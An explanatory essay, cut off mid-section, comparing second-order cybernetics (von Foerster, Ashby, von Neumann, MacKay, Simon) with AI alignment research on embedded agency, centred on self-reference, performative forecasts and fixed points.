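# Observer inclusion in cybernetics and embedded agency in AI alignment theory

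## The question and the ideas it needs

Second-order cybernetics and the theory of embedded agency both deal with observers that belong to the world they describe. The first took shape in the late 1960s, and researchers in AI alignment began to develop the second around 2012. Anyone who publishes a forecast can be such an observer. Suppose a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank. Some depositors who read the estimate use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run now depends on the published number.

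Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put figures on this case. They write p for the printed probability of a run and f(p) for the probability once readers have reacted to it, and they choose the function

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10).

If the paper prints 30%, the true chance becomes 24.6%, and if it prints 70%, the true chance becomes 71.8%. Only 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate after publication. The newspaper can therefore choose among three correct forecasts with very different consequences for the bank, so a system built only to report on the world also affects what happens in it.

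Cyberneticians of the late 1960s demanded that a theory of any system account for the observer who produces the theory. More than forty years later, people working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, asked how an agent can reason and choose when it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. The two concerns are clearly similar, but whether the earlier work anticipated the later is harder to settle, partly because "anticipated" can mean several things.

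### The two groups

The cyberneticians gathered around Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist and engineer who moved to the United States in 1949. On 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, whose archives describe it as a center for the study of "computational principles in living organisms." Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL*, describes a small and very mixed group. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who had written a standard cybernetics textbook, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther were professors there. The English cybernetician Gordon Pask and the Swedish logician Lars Löfgren were visiting professors. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela published early versions of their theory of living systems as laboratory reports.

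The US Air Force and Navy paid for much of this work. Around 1970 the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research money to projects with direct military applications, and the laboratory had no such projects. Von Foerster sought retirement in 1974, and the university finished closing the laboratory two years later. The laboratory's last project was a course and book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, which presented the older study of "observed systems" alongside a new study of "observing systems".

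The other group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that the values of such a system would be a serious problem, and most of the institute's research turned to that. It took its present name in 2013. By MIRI's account, its research from then until 2018 concentrated on foundational mathematical problems. Its researchers called this work agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agents that reason and choose.

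MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, according to its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024), and now puts most of its effort into public outreach and governance. The work continues. The *Embedded Agency* topic page on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early essays, lists posts up to September 2026.

The laboratory had been closed for more than two decades when MIRI began, and the groups had different aims. Von Foerster started from perception and the organization of living things and moved toward a general theory of knowledge. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand machines that might one day be more capable than their builders.

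### Observers, agents and models

Feedback is a loop in which the result of an action shapes the next action. In a heating system, the thermostat switches on the boiler, the room warms, the sensor registers the warmth, and the thermostat switches the boiler off. Cybernetics began as the study of such loops in animals and machines.

An observer is anyone or anything that describes, measures or models a system. An engineer who draws a diagram of a thermostat's heating loop is an observer, and so, in a minimal sense, is the thermostat's sensor. The diagram leaves out the engineer, but with a thermostat this does no harm, because the room's temperature does not depend on the diagram.

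If a computer replaces the thermostat and chooses when to heat the house to keep the residents comfortable at low cost, it is an agent, something that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is what it senses and acts on, here the house, the weather and the people. To heat the bedrooms by seven, it has to predict how fast they will warm. It does this with a world model, an internal representation of things such as insulation, outdoor temperature and the residents' habits.

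A designer would normally include the house in that model and leave out the computer. But the computer is in the house, and its circuits give off heat, some of which its own sensor picks up. Residents who have learned its schedule open a window before it switches on. To predict the temperature well, the computer may need a model that includes itself as another object in the building. An embedded agent is, like this computer, a physical part of the environment it models and acts on.

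Cyberneticians used the word "observer", while alignment researchers mostly write about agents. An observer describes and an agent acts, but a description can also be an act. The newspaper's AI system only describes, but because depositors read its description, publishing it is an act that a full account of the bank's prospects has to include.

### Self-reference

The heating computer's model refers to the computer that holds it, and the newspaper's forecast is about an event that depends on the forecast. Both are cases of self-reference, in which a statement, program or model refers to itself or to something that depends on it. The oldest puzzle about self-reference is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

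Let x stand for the truth value of the sentence. The sentence is true exactly when it is not true, which gives the equation

x = not-x.

The equation x = not-x has no solution if x must be either true or false. If x is true, not-x is false, and vice versa, so the two sides always differ. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the equation becomes x = 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

Self-reference does not always lead to a contradiction. "This sentence is true" also refers to itself, but its equation is x = x, which holds whether x is true or false. The equation therefore doesn't determine the sentence's value, whereas the liar's equation has no solution. The outcome depends on how the value on one side of the equation is determined by the value on the other.

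*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the main survey of that subject, gives the liar paradox a physical form. A mapmaker has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. An ordinary map can be accurate because the land doesn't change while someone draws it, whereas this map affects where the road goes.

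A social forecast can defeat or fulfil itself. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) illustrates this with traffic jams and bank runs. Because drivers want to avoid each other, a forecast of a jam on the bridge can clear the bridge, so the forecast behaves like the liar sentence. A forecast of a bank run behaves like "This sentence is true", since it can start a run when depositors want to do what other depositors do.

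### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function f is a value x that f leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. The bank's three accurate forecasts are the fixed points of the readers' reaction. For example, a forecast of 10% leads to an outcome of 10%.

If f(x) = x/2 + 1, the equation f(x) = x has only one solution, x = 2. Applying f repeatedly also leads toward 2 from any starting value. Starting at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, while starting at 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Each step halves the distance to 2, because f(x) − 2 = (x − 2)/2.

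The function f(x) = 1 − x has a fixed point at 1/2, since 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, but the obvious way to find it, applying f repeatedly, fails from any other starting value. Starting at 0.3, for example, gives 0.7, then 0.3, then 0.7, and so on. Because f(x) − 1/2 = −(x − 1/2), each step moves the value to the other side of 1/2 and leaves it exactly as far away.

This function, which takes p to 1 − p, also describes the liar sentence. It has no fixed point if p must be 0 or 1, but it has one at 1/2 if values in between are allowed. Whether that resolves the problem satisfactorily depends on what the values mean. It takes some explaining to say what a "half true" sentence is, whereas a 50% chance of a traffic jam is easy to understand. If drivers react to a published probability p in a way that makes the actual probability 1 − p, then 50% is the only accurate forecast.

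Economists applied this idea to forecasting in the 1950s. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, had argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a theorem from topology. As Palacio-Vera presents it, the outcome is p = R(P), where P is the public prediction and R is the public's reaction, and the prediction is correct when R(P) = P. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a P if R is continuous and keeps its values within bounds. If P is a single probability, the graph of R from 0 to 1 starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals prediction, and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal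 somewhere.

An accurate forecast may not exist if drivers' response to it is discontinuous. Suppose every driver avoids the bridge when the printed chance of a jam is 50% or more, and takes it otherwise. A jam is then certain after any forecast below 50% and impossible after any other, so no forecast is accurate.

Even where an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the 1954 argument requires forecasters to know R in full, including how far the public will believe them, and in practice they may never know it. Trial and error can find the forecast if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by an amount that is smaller by at least a fixed proportion. Under that condition, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repetition leads to it, as with x/2 + 1. The bank example does not meet this condition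 everywhere. If the newspaper starts at 50% and each day prints the probability that the previous day's number produced, the forecast goes to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and drifts down toward 10%. From 70% it climbs toward 90%. It settles on 60% only if it starts there.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the continuity requirement and let the forecaster randomize. He gave an efficient procedure for learning forecasts that agree with outcomes under a chosen collection of statistical tests. He also showed that such forecasts can pass the tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, so a fixed point can be consistent with its own effects without being useful.

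A forecaster may also have reasons to avoid the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues studied scoring rules that reward honest probabilities when the forecast cannot affect the event. They proved that when the forecast can affect the event, the forecast with the highest expected score is in general not a fixed point. They also proved that for every such rule there are cases where this happens even though only one fixed point exists.

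### What "anticipated" could mean

The weakest claim is that someone stated the same problem earlier. The evidence for it must come from the texts and go beyond shared vocabulary, since two authors can both write about observers and self-reference while asking quite different questions. Morgenstern meets this standard for public forecasting, because he asked whether a forecast can be right when people respond to it, and Perdomo takes up that question.

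A stronger claim is that someone obtained the same result earlier. Checking it requires comparing the two results and their assumptions, as Perdomo does for his own work. He writes y for the outcome, p for the forecast and x for whatever the forecaster knows about the case beforehand, and he requires the average of c(x, p)(y − p) to be close to zero for every test c in some collection. If the collection contains only the constant 1, the requirement is that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, which is the condition he attributes to the 1954 papers. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani therefore anticipated Perdomo in showing that forecasts meeting the weakest version of the requirement exist, but they did not have the stronger versions or an efficient way to find any of these forecasts.

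Showing that one work influenced another takes historical evidence, such as citations, letters, acknowledgements, shared teachers or an author's own testimony. Some evidence of this kind survives for forecasting. Simon remarked that he had learned of the issue from Friedrich Hayek, and Perdomo credits Grunberg and Modigliani with inspiring his title. Matching mathematical results are weaker evidence and cannot settle the question. Both 1954 papers rely on Brouwer's theorem, for example, but that alone would be consistent with borrowing in either direction or with both drawing on earlier work in topology. A reader can also be influenced by an older book without reaching a matching result, by taking up its question and answering it differently.

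Influence can also pass indirectly between research groups. According to Müller, von Foerster's ideas circulated among family therapists after he left Illinois, and later among management consultants, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made several of them central to his theory of society. A reader could have picked up the ideas from any of these people without reading a report from the laboratory, and would then have cited them, if anyone, rather than the laboratory.

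## 1948 to 1960: observers, predictors and self-describing machines in early cybernetics

In the late 1940s, a group of scientists began meeting every year in New York to discuss feedback, with support from the Josiah Macy Foundation. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) says the group included Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics"; John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing; and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Von Foerster joined soon after he reached the United States and edited the volumes from the meetings.

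Historians now call most of this early work first-order cybernetics, which studies feedback and control in systems as if the observer were outside them. But several people in and around the group had already noticed that observers affect what they observe, and von Neumann had worked out how a machine can contain a description of itself.

### Observers who disturb what they study

Some of Wiener's friends hoped that the new science would do for society what physics had done for nature. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) warned against this hope, arguing that the exact sciences had succeeded where the phenomenon is largely isolated from the observer. An astronomer has no visible effect on a star. Physicists do disturb individual particles, but they live on a much larger scale, and usually only the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles matters to them.

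Social scientists have no such distance from what they study. Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had studied would ever be quite the same afterwards. He mentioned missionaries who wrote down their own misunderstandings of a language and so turned them into its rules. He added that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. Economists also have little data, because the business cycles they study run their course within a generation or so. He concluded that social research could never be accurate to "more than a very few decimal places", and that much of the subject should be left to historians.

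Wiener therefore treated the observer's influence as a limit on accuracy. He did not propose a theory that includes the investigator as part of the system, although such a theory sometimes helps. For example, a newspaper that knows how its readers react to a forecast can allow for that reaction when making it.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that an experimenter temporarily couples himself to the system he studies. His main example was the Black Box, a sealed device whose workings the experimenter cannot see. The experimenter acts on the box by moving its levers, and the box acts on the experimenter through its dials, so the two form one system with feedback.

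Ashby called the experimenter's record a protocol, a list of input and output states in order of time. He argued that everything anyone can learn about the box comes from re-coding this list. In his worked example, the box has two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j, and the protocol has 17 entries. Sorting them shows that output h is always followed by j when the input is α and by h again when it is β. Every other combination in the record is just as regular, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine.

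The output g occurs only once, at the start, and no setting of the levers brings it back. Ashby called such states inaccessible. His most dramatic example was an enemy mine that explodes while someone examines it, and he described an animal that learns during an experiment in the same way. A psychologist can usually start again with a new animal of the same species, but Wiener's anthropologist can't start again with an identical village.

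Ashby also showed how two competent observers can disagree about whether a box has a memory. The first can see both of its parts, and explains the behaviour of one by the present state of the other. The second cannot see that other part, but can predict the behaviour equally well by taking into account what the input was a step earlier. He therefore reports that the box has a memory, and the first observer denies it. Ashby did not take sides, because the two were talking about different systems. Whether the box has a memory depends on how much of it the observer can see, and second-order cyberneticians would later say something very similar about properties in general.

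However, Ashby described all this from the outside. He reminded his readers that he and they knew everything about the box, including the part that the second observer could not see. The table derived from the protocol describes the box but not the experimenter or the experimenter's model of the box (Ashby turned to models inside machines in a theorem about regulators, published in 1970). He also required coupled machines to affect each other only through their inputs. Alignment theorists would later call an agent of this kind dualistic, because it interacts with its environment only through fixed inputs and outputs. A mine that explodes in the experimenter's hands breaks Ashby's rule, but he used the example only to illustrate the loss of a state in the mine.

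### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann approached self-reference from biology, asking in a September 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, how anything can reproduce itself. A machine that builds another machine must apparently contain a complete description of its product and the equipment to follow it. It should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves. Self-copying also seems to lead to an infinite regress, because the description is part of the machine and would need a description of its own, and so on.

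He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. Some of these parts can form a chain that works like a punched tape, and a tape can describe any machine that the parts can make. The design then needs three devices:

- A is a constructor. If it receives a tape that describes some machine, it collects the parts and builds that machine.
- B is a copier. It duplicates any tape, whatever the marks on it mean.
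- C is a controller. It makes A build the machine on the tape, makes B copy the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann called the three together D. Since D consists of the standard parts, a tape can describe it, and he called this tape I_D. When D receives I_D, the constructor builds a second D, the copier makes a second I_D, and the controller puts the one into the other:

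D + I_D → (D + I_D) + (D + I_D).

The regress does not arise, because I_D describes only D and not the tape. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it or needing a description of it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, calls this double use of the tape the fundamental aspect of the design. The definition is not circular either, because the design of D is complete before anyone writes I_D. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, used the tape in the same two ways in a working implementation in 1995.

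In the early 1950s von Neumann moved the problem to a flat grid of cells, where a tape lists the required state of every cell in a rectangle. For a rectangle of a by b cells, the tape needs at least 2ab + 12 cells. A machine that fits into ten by ten cells therefore needs a tape of at least 212 cells, more than twice the size of the machine. With this notation no machine can hold a tape that describes the whole machine, tape included, which is why the copier is necessary.

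Von Neumann also considered a machine that examines itself instead of reading a description from a tape. To find out what state a part is in, the machine would have to stimulate it, and a working part might respond by changing itself and its neighbours. This is the same difficulty Wiener found with the stock market, but within a single machine. A tape doesn't change when the machine reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that direct self-examination would run into logical paradoxes, so he kept to the passive description on tape.

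The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a closely related theorem in 1938. Informally, it means that a program can have access to its own code (Keller, 2010, *The Recursion Theorem*). More exactly, for any program f(x, y) that takes code x and data y, there is a program e that, for any data y, does what f(e, y) does. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) treats f as a blueprint for what a program should do with its own code. For example, if f prints x, then e prints its own code, and if f counts the characters in x, then e counts the characters in its own code.

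An English sentence can use the same trick:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole line again. The words occur once as an order and once as material to copy.

For programs, the construction needs an operation S that fixes the first input of a two-input program. If p is such a program, S(p, v) is the code of a program that takes y and runs p on v and y. Now let q be the program that takes x and y, computes S(x, x), and runs f on the result and y. The program e is S(q, q). Running e on y runs q on q and y, which computes S(q, q), or e, and then runs f on e and y, as the theorem requires. In S(q, q), q is used once as the program to run and once as data, just as the tape in von Neumann's machine is used once as instructions and once as an object to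 copy.

According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene had in essence built a self-reproducing program before the first computer existed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives both self-printing programs and von Neumann's automaton directly from Kleene's theorem. This is fair as far as the logic goes, but the theorem does not cover parts floating in a reservoir, and von Neumann still had to describe a constructor that could assemble them. In his lecture, von Neumann traced his principle to Alan Turing, whose universal machine reads a description of any computing machine and imitates it. Contemporaries also saw the connection between the logic and the biology. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) placed questions in the style of the logician Kurt Gödel and the self-reproduction of machines in one field.

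An embedded agent that models its world needs something like this, because its model has to refer to a thing that contains the model. But von Neumann's machine uses its description only to build and copy. It makes no predictions or choices. The tape describes D as it is before D starts work, and leaves out the reservoir around it.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Once a program can obtain its own code, it can also frustrate anyone who predicts it. Keller gives the standard example. Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether a given program accepts a given input. Then someone could write a program N that obtains its own code, asks H whether N will accept its current input, and does the opposite. Whatever H answers about N is wrong, so H cannot exist. The answer would have to satisfy the liar's equation, x = not-x. (Reflective oracles, which alignment researchers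 introduced in the 2010s, get around this by randomizing some answers.)

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper made an argument of this kind about physics. Izolda Takács credits him with being the first to argue, in a two-part paper, that a physical predictor cannot predict itself, a conclusion he derived from Gödel's work. If he was right, some events cannot be predicted from inside the world even under classical physics.

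The weaker version of the claim is that for every predictor there is some event it cannot predict, though another predictor might. The program N is an example, because it defeats only the predictor it consults. Someone else who knows which fallible predictor N consults can run that predictor, reverse its answer, and predict N correctly. The stronger version is that there is a single event that no predictor in the world could foresee, however powerful. Popper tried to establish the stronger version, but his argument was not fully convincing, as he seems to have admitted.

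Takács concludes from the paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That follows if determinism means that somebody inside the world could predict everything in it. If it only means that each state of the world fixes the next, the paradox does not refute it, since N can be a deterministic program.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist and cybernetician who worked on the brain and on machines, made a more successful case for an event of the second kind. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1952) had told a London audience that an artificial organism could in principle pass any test of mentality based on its activity. In 1960 he published a paper in the journal *Mind* on what he called the logical indeterminacy of a free choice.

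Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of a woman's brain and all the laws that govern it, and calculates that she will order tea. If he keeps the prediction to himself, he may well be right. MacKay asked whether the woman would be mistaken not to believe it. Anyone who accepts astronomers' theory and data must also accept the date they predict for an eclipse. MacKay argued that the woman's choice is different because her beliefs affect the state of her brain. The scientist based his calculation on the state of her brain before she believed the prediction, so if she came to believe it, his data would be out of date.

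The scientist could allow for this and look for a prediction that will come true if she believes it, which is a fixed point in the language of the previous section. MacKay replied that such a prediction is correct only if she believes it, so she would make no error by rejecting it. Onlookers can all agree in advance about what she will do, but she is not obliged to accept any prediction until she has made up her mind.

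MacKay took this to show that she is free in a real sense, but that conclusion is more doubtful. One critic has found a fallacy in his reasoning about what is possible and necessary, but thinks the argument can be repaired. Whether or not she is free, a complete and correct physical account of a chooser, calculated by someone else, may be useless to the chooser as a guide to what she must do. This is the part of the argument that matters most for embedded agents.

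Simon's 1954 paper on elections had a more hopeful conclusion. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* defines the two reactions that concerned him. In a bandwagon effect the early leader's lead grows, and in an underdog effect the runner-up catches up. Which effect normally prevails is still disputed and may vary by country.

Take an underdog effect in which a published forecast p produces a vote share of 0.6 − 0.2p for a certain candidate. If the newspaper predicts 60%, she gets 48% and loses a two-way race that the paper said she would win. The forecast comes true only if

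p = 0.6 − 0.2p,

which gives 1.2p = 0.6, so p = 0.5. No other forecast is accurate. Trial and error also leads there if voters react in the same way each time, because each error is a fifth of the one before, in the opposite direction.

Simon used Brouwer's theorem to prove that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the vote depends continuously on the forecast. A later critic was strictly right to object that votes are not continuous. With only five voters, the possible shares are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If the result is the possible share nearest to 0.6 − 0.2p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 40% produces 60%, a forecast of 60% produces 40%, and no forecast is exactly right. But with 1,000,001 voters and the same rule, the best forecast misses by a single vote, so the objection matters little in practice.

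Simon and MacKay do not contradict each other. Simon showed that a pollster can publish a correct numerical prediction about a crowd even though each person in it can still ignore the prediction, while MacKay considered a single person who hears a prediction about herself.

Of the people who worked on these paradoxes of prediction, only MacKay was a cybernetician. Popper was a philosopher of science, and Simon was a political scientist and economist. Kleene, whose theorem gives the cleanest version of the self-describing machine, was a mathematical logician. An alignment researcher who uses fixed points or programs with access to their own code may therefore have learned about them from logic or economics rather than from cybernetics.

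### Von Foerster and the choice of a boundary

On 5 May 1959, von Foerster told a Chicago symposium on self-organizing systems that no such systems exist.

Von Foerster's argument used entropy, a measure of disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. A system that organizes itself becomes more orderly, so its entropy falls, and the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. If the system loses 3 units and the surroundings gain 5, the total entropy within a boundary drawn around both rises by 2. If the boundary encloses only the system, and nothing can cross it, the system is isolated and its entropy cannot fall. The same problem arises for any smaller region inside the system. He was willing to keep the term "self-organizing system", but only for a system in constant exchange with an environment that can supply it with energy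 and order.

Von Foerster then had to show that there is an environment. He imagined a businessman in a bowler hat who insists that he alone is real and that everyone else exists in his imagination. The people he imagines can say the same, and he may be a figure in their imagination. Von Foerster resolved the contradiction by postulating a real world, which serves as a common frame of reference for at least two observers. This is a weak proof, since the businessman could reject the postulate. But it makes reality something that observers have to share, an idea von Foerster was still working on decades later.

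Von Foerster had more trouble with the boundary. If a system has no skin, he told the symposium, "it is up to us to define the closed boundary of our system." An investigator may choose a promising region and find that it does not organize itself. He can instead define the system as whatever region is becoming more orderly, but then he needs an instrument that can find such regions as they move, change shape and disappear, and von Foerster knew of none. Von Foerster also warned that even when we know where the observer stands, the observer may struggle to say what he sees.

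He measured order by a formula from Claude Shannon's theory of information, R = 1 − H/Hm, where H is the system's entropy and Hm is the greatest entropy it could have. R is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in perfect order. Order can increase because H falls or because Hm rises. With H = 2 and Hm = 4, for example, R is 0.5, and if new elements raise Hm to 5 while H stays the same, R rises to 0.6. Pouring sand into a bucket also raises Hm, but he explained that it doesn't count as self-organization because the sand arrives in disorder, so H rises too. Keeping H constant would mean placing each new grain in line with the others.

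Both H and Hm depend on which elements belong to the system and which of their states count as different. Two investigators who draw the boundary differently can therefore measure different amounts of order in the same bucket, much as Ashby's two observers disagreed about the memory of the same box. Von Foerster said that somebody has to make these choices, but his formula had no term for that person.

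## 1968 to 1984: second-order cybernetics and its formal tools

In the 1970s, von Foerster's main subject became the observer, whom his 1959 formula had left out. At a colloquium in Royaumont, France, in September 1972, he said that physicists had already had to include the observer in their science. Einstein had made measurements relative to the observer's reference frame, and Heisenberg had shown that observing a particle disturbs it. But physicists still had no theory of the observer. Von Foerster believed that only living organisms could observe, so he assigned the task of developing one to biologists.

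Because a biologist is also a living organism, a biologist's theory of observers covers the biologist too. Von Foerster concluded that the theory must account even for the act of writing it. He knew that this self-reference could lead to paradoxes such as "I am a liar", but he thought that leaving the observer out had crippled the study of life.

### Why start with the observer

The lecture, "Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things", consists of twelve propositions, and the twelfth sends the reader back to the first. Von Foerster defined an organism as something that computes the relations that keep it intact, so the organism appears on both sides of its own formula. He also made information depend on the listener. If a listener can work out m relations between a remark and her own picture of her surroundings, the remark gives her log₂ m bits, so eight relations give three bits and two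 give one. This definition of information includes the observer, but no formula in the lecture represents a biologist writing a theory, so von Foerster did not meet the demand he had stated.

Maturana had reached a similar position through research on vision. In *Biology of Cognition*, a 1970 laboratory report, he argued that a nerve cell responds to whatever activity reaches it, whether it began with a lamp in the room or elsewhere in the brain. Only an observer who can see both the animal and the room can say that the animal is looking at the lamp. That observer is also an animal with a brain, so any account of how animals know things applies to the person giving it. Maturana summed this up in the sentence "Anything said is said by an observer." He started from the observer because even "animal" and "environment" are distinctions that an observer has drawn.

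In "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", an address published in 1979, von Foerster called "Anything said is said by an observer" Maturana's first theorem and added that anything said is also said to an observer. The title phrase goes back to an address Margaret Mead gave in 1967. Von Foerster proposed using the name "first-order" for work on systems that someone observes, and "second-order" for what he called "the cybernetics of observing systems", in which the systems themselves observe. Pask had made a similar division according to purpose. An engineer makes a first-order stipulation when he decides what a thermostat is for, and a second-order one when he decides what his own purpose is.

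Maturana's sentence is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply that every description must mention its author. A photograph depends on a lens but can show a mountain without showing the lens. Von Foerster attacked the rule that the observer's properties should not enter the description, arguing that an observer without properties could not describe anything. That is a good argument that an observer's abilities play a part in producing a description, but not that the finished text must mention them.

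Von Foerster had a better argument about particular subjects. He said that if a man calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about the man and very little about the painting. In a later talk in Paris, he said that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a theory that aims to be complete has to cover its own writing. A complete theory of a thermostat, by contrast, doesn't have to cover the engineer who wrote it.

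In his talk "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", von Foerster said that the essential tools for a theory of the observer already existed. They were a calculus of infinite recursions, in which an operation acts on its own results without end, and Varela's calculus of self-reference.

### Objects as fixed points

Von Foerster set out his use of infinite recursion most clearly in "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", which he presented in Geneva in June 1976 for the eightieth birthday of Jean Piaget, the developmental psychologist. A creature's sensations depend on its movements, s = S(m), and its movements depend on its sensations, m = M(s). Putting these together gives

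s = S(M(s)),

so each sensation depends on earlier sensations by way of movement.

He then combined everything observed into one variable, obs, and everything that turns one observation into the next into one operator, COORD. If the first observation is obs₀, the next is COORD(obs₀), and the one after that is COORD(COORD(obs₀)). Von Foerster let this go on without limit and wrote

obs∞ = COORD(COORD(COORD(…))).

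The first observation has dropped out of the expression. Taking away the outermost COORD leaves an endless row of COORDs, just as before, so

obs∞ = COORD(obs∞).

Any state the loop settles into is therefore a fixed point of COORD. Von Foerster called such a point an eigenvalue, or an eigenbehaviour when what repeats is a behaviour.

Von Foerster's first numerical example was the rule x/2 + 1, which converges to 2 from any starting value. If x is the pressure of a ball on an infant's palm, each adjustment of the infant's grip changes the pressure from x to x/2 + 1. Starting from 4, the pressure goes to 3, then 2.5, and reaches 2.001 after eleven steps. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5, then 1.75, and reaches 1.999 after ten. The starting pressure therefore can't be inferred from the final one. In his view, what the infant takes to be an object is a token for this stable behaviour.

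The formula makes it easy to overlook what the world contributes. S stands for the feedback the infant gets from squeezing, and a sponge pushes back less than a wooden ball. If the rule for the sponge is x/2 + 1/2, the pressure settles at 1 instead of 2. COORD combines S and M, and von Foerster described it as something the subject performs, though he admitted that his compressed notation lost some detail.

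### Testing the general claims

Von Foerster did not assume that eigenvalues exist and wrote of them only "should there exist" any. But he claimed that they are always discrete, with gaps between them, even when observations vary continuously. He reasoned that a tiny disturbance either dies out or carries the observation to another eigenvalue.

The identity function, f(x) = x, is a simple counterexample. Every number is a fixed point, so there are no gaps between fixed points, and a value disturbed from 2 to 2.001 stays at 2.001. Neuroscientists have used a similar continuum, a line of resting states, to model the circuit that holds the eyes still in any of a continuous range of directions. Von Foerster's own appendix contains another counterexample. He gave eˣ as the eigenfunction of differentiation because it is its own derivative. But every multiple of eˣ, such as 2eˣ or 2.001eˣ, is also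 its own derivative, so these eigenfunctions form a continuum too.

The argument about disturbances also fails for 1 − x. After a disturbance from 1/2 to 0.51, the values alternate between 0.49 and 0.51 and never return to 1/2, the only fixed point.

Another of von Foerster's examples, the function e^(cos x), behaves similarly. Its only fixed point is about 1.303. Applying the function repeatedly from 1.31 gives 1.294, 1.314 and 1.289, each further from the fixed point than the last. The values end up alternating between 2.4452 and 0.4643. Von Foerster counted these two numbers as eigenvalues that imply each other. But neither satisfies his equation obs = COORD(obs), because each is a fixed point only when the function is applied twice.

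The function x + 1 has no fixed point, because no number equals itself plus one. Von Foerster knew of such cases. He found that "thirty-one" and "thirty-three" both make the sentence "This sentence has … letters" true, but he found no number word that works in "This sentence is composed of … letters". With "thirty-six" in the gap, that sentence has 40 letters, and with "forty" it has 36, so anyone who keeps correcting the number alternates between the two.

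The claim about disturbances holds under extra conditions when each observation is a single number. Suppose that f is continuous and maps a closed, bounded interval into itself, which rules out x + 1. Suppose also that f never decreases as x grows, which rules out 1 − x and e^(cos x). If f(x) is greater than x, then f(f(x)) is at least as great as f(x), and so on, so the sequence never decreases. Because the sequence is bounded, it converges, and because f is continuous, its limit is a fixed point. The same argument applies in the other direction if f(x) is less than x. If the fixed points also have gaps between them, every small disturbance either dies out or leads to another fixed point. The bank forecasts of the first section behave like this between 10% and 90%, where a small change from 60% leads to one end or the other.

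However, this argument assumes the gaps between fixed points that von Foerster wanted to prove. Proving them requires another condition, for example that the slope of f at a fixed point is never exactly 1. In many of the loops that cyberneticians study, f is also decreasing, because a hand that has gone too far to the right corrects itself by moving left. Such a loop settles down if each error is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion, but if that holds everywhere, there is only one fixed point and so only one object. A creature that recognizes many objects needs a rule that shrinks errors near each of them but not everywhere, and von Foerster did not show that organisms have such rules.

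Von Foerster also claimed that eigenvalues are composable, giving the example that breaking a piece of chalk produces pieces of chalk. His proof begins by assuming that combining two eigenvalues gives a third. This is false for the rule x/2 + 1 and ordinary addition, because 2 is an eigenvalue but 2 + 2 is not, since the rule takes 4 to 3.

Later writers disagree about how much von Foerster proved. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, say he showed that eigenforms, the observations that stay the same under such a loop, are inevitable. Stern (2020), in *A Sharper Image*, builds a philosophy of science on the same idea but says that convergence requires regularity conditions, a claim the counterexamples support. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes von Foerster as saying that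 solutions exist "under certain conditions".

### Whether objects are only subjective

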